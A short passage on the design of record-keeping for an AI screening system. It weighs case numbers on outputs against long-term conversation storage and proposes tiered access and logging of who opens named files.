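The case number would have helped the injured colleagues. The police found the answer on paper and could have used its number to ask the company for the score and the threshold, even if the company had stored no conversations. A careful attacker would cut the number off, so this helps only in some cases. Keeping every conversation for ten years would help in more cases, but it would mean watching millions of people who did nothing wrong.

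Fewer people should have access to the full records than to the review queue. An appeal reviewer needs one case, and an auditor needs a random sample with the names removed. A manager checking whether a threshold works needs only the totals. The system should log each time someone opens a named file, so that a scientist whose name stays in the archive after a mistaken flag can find out who has opened their file.
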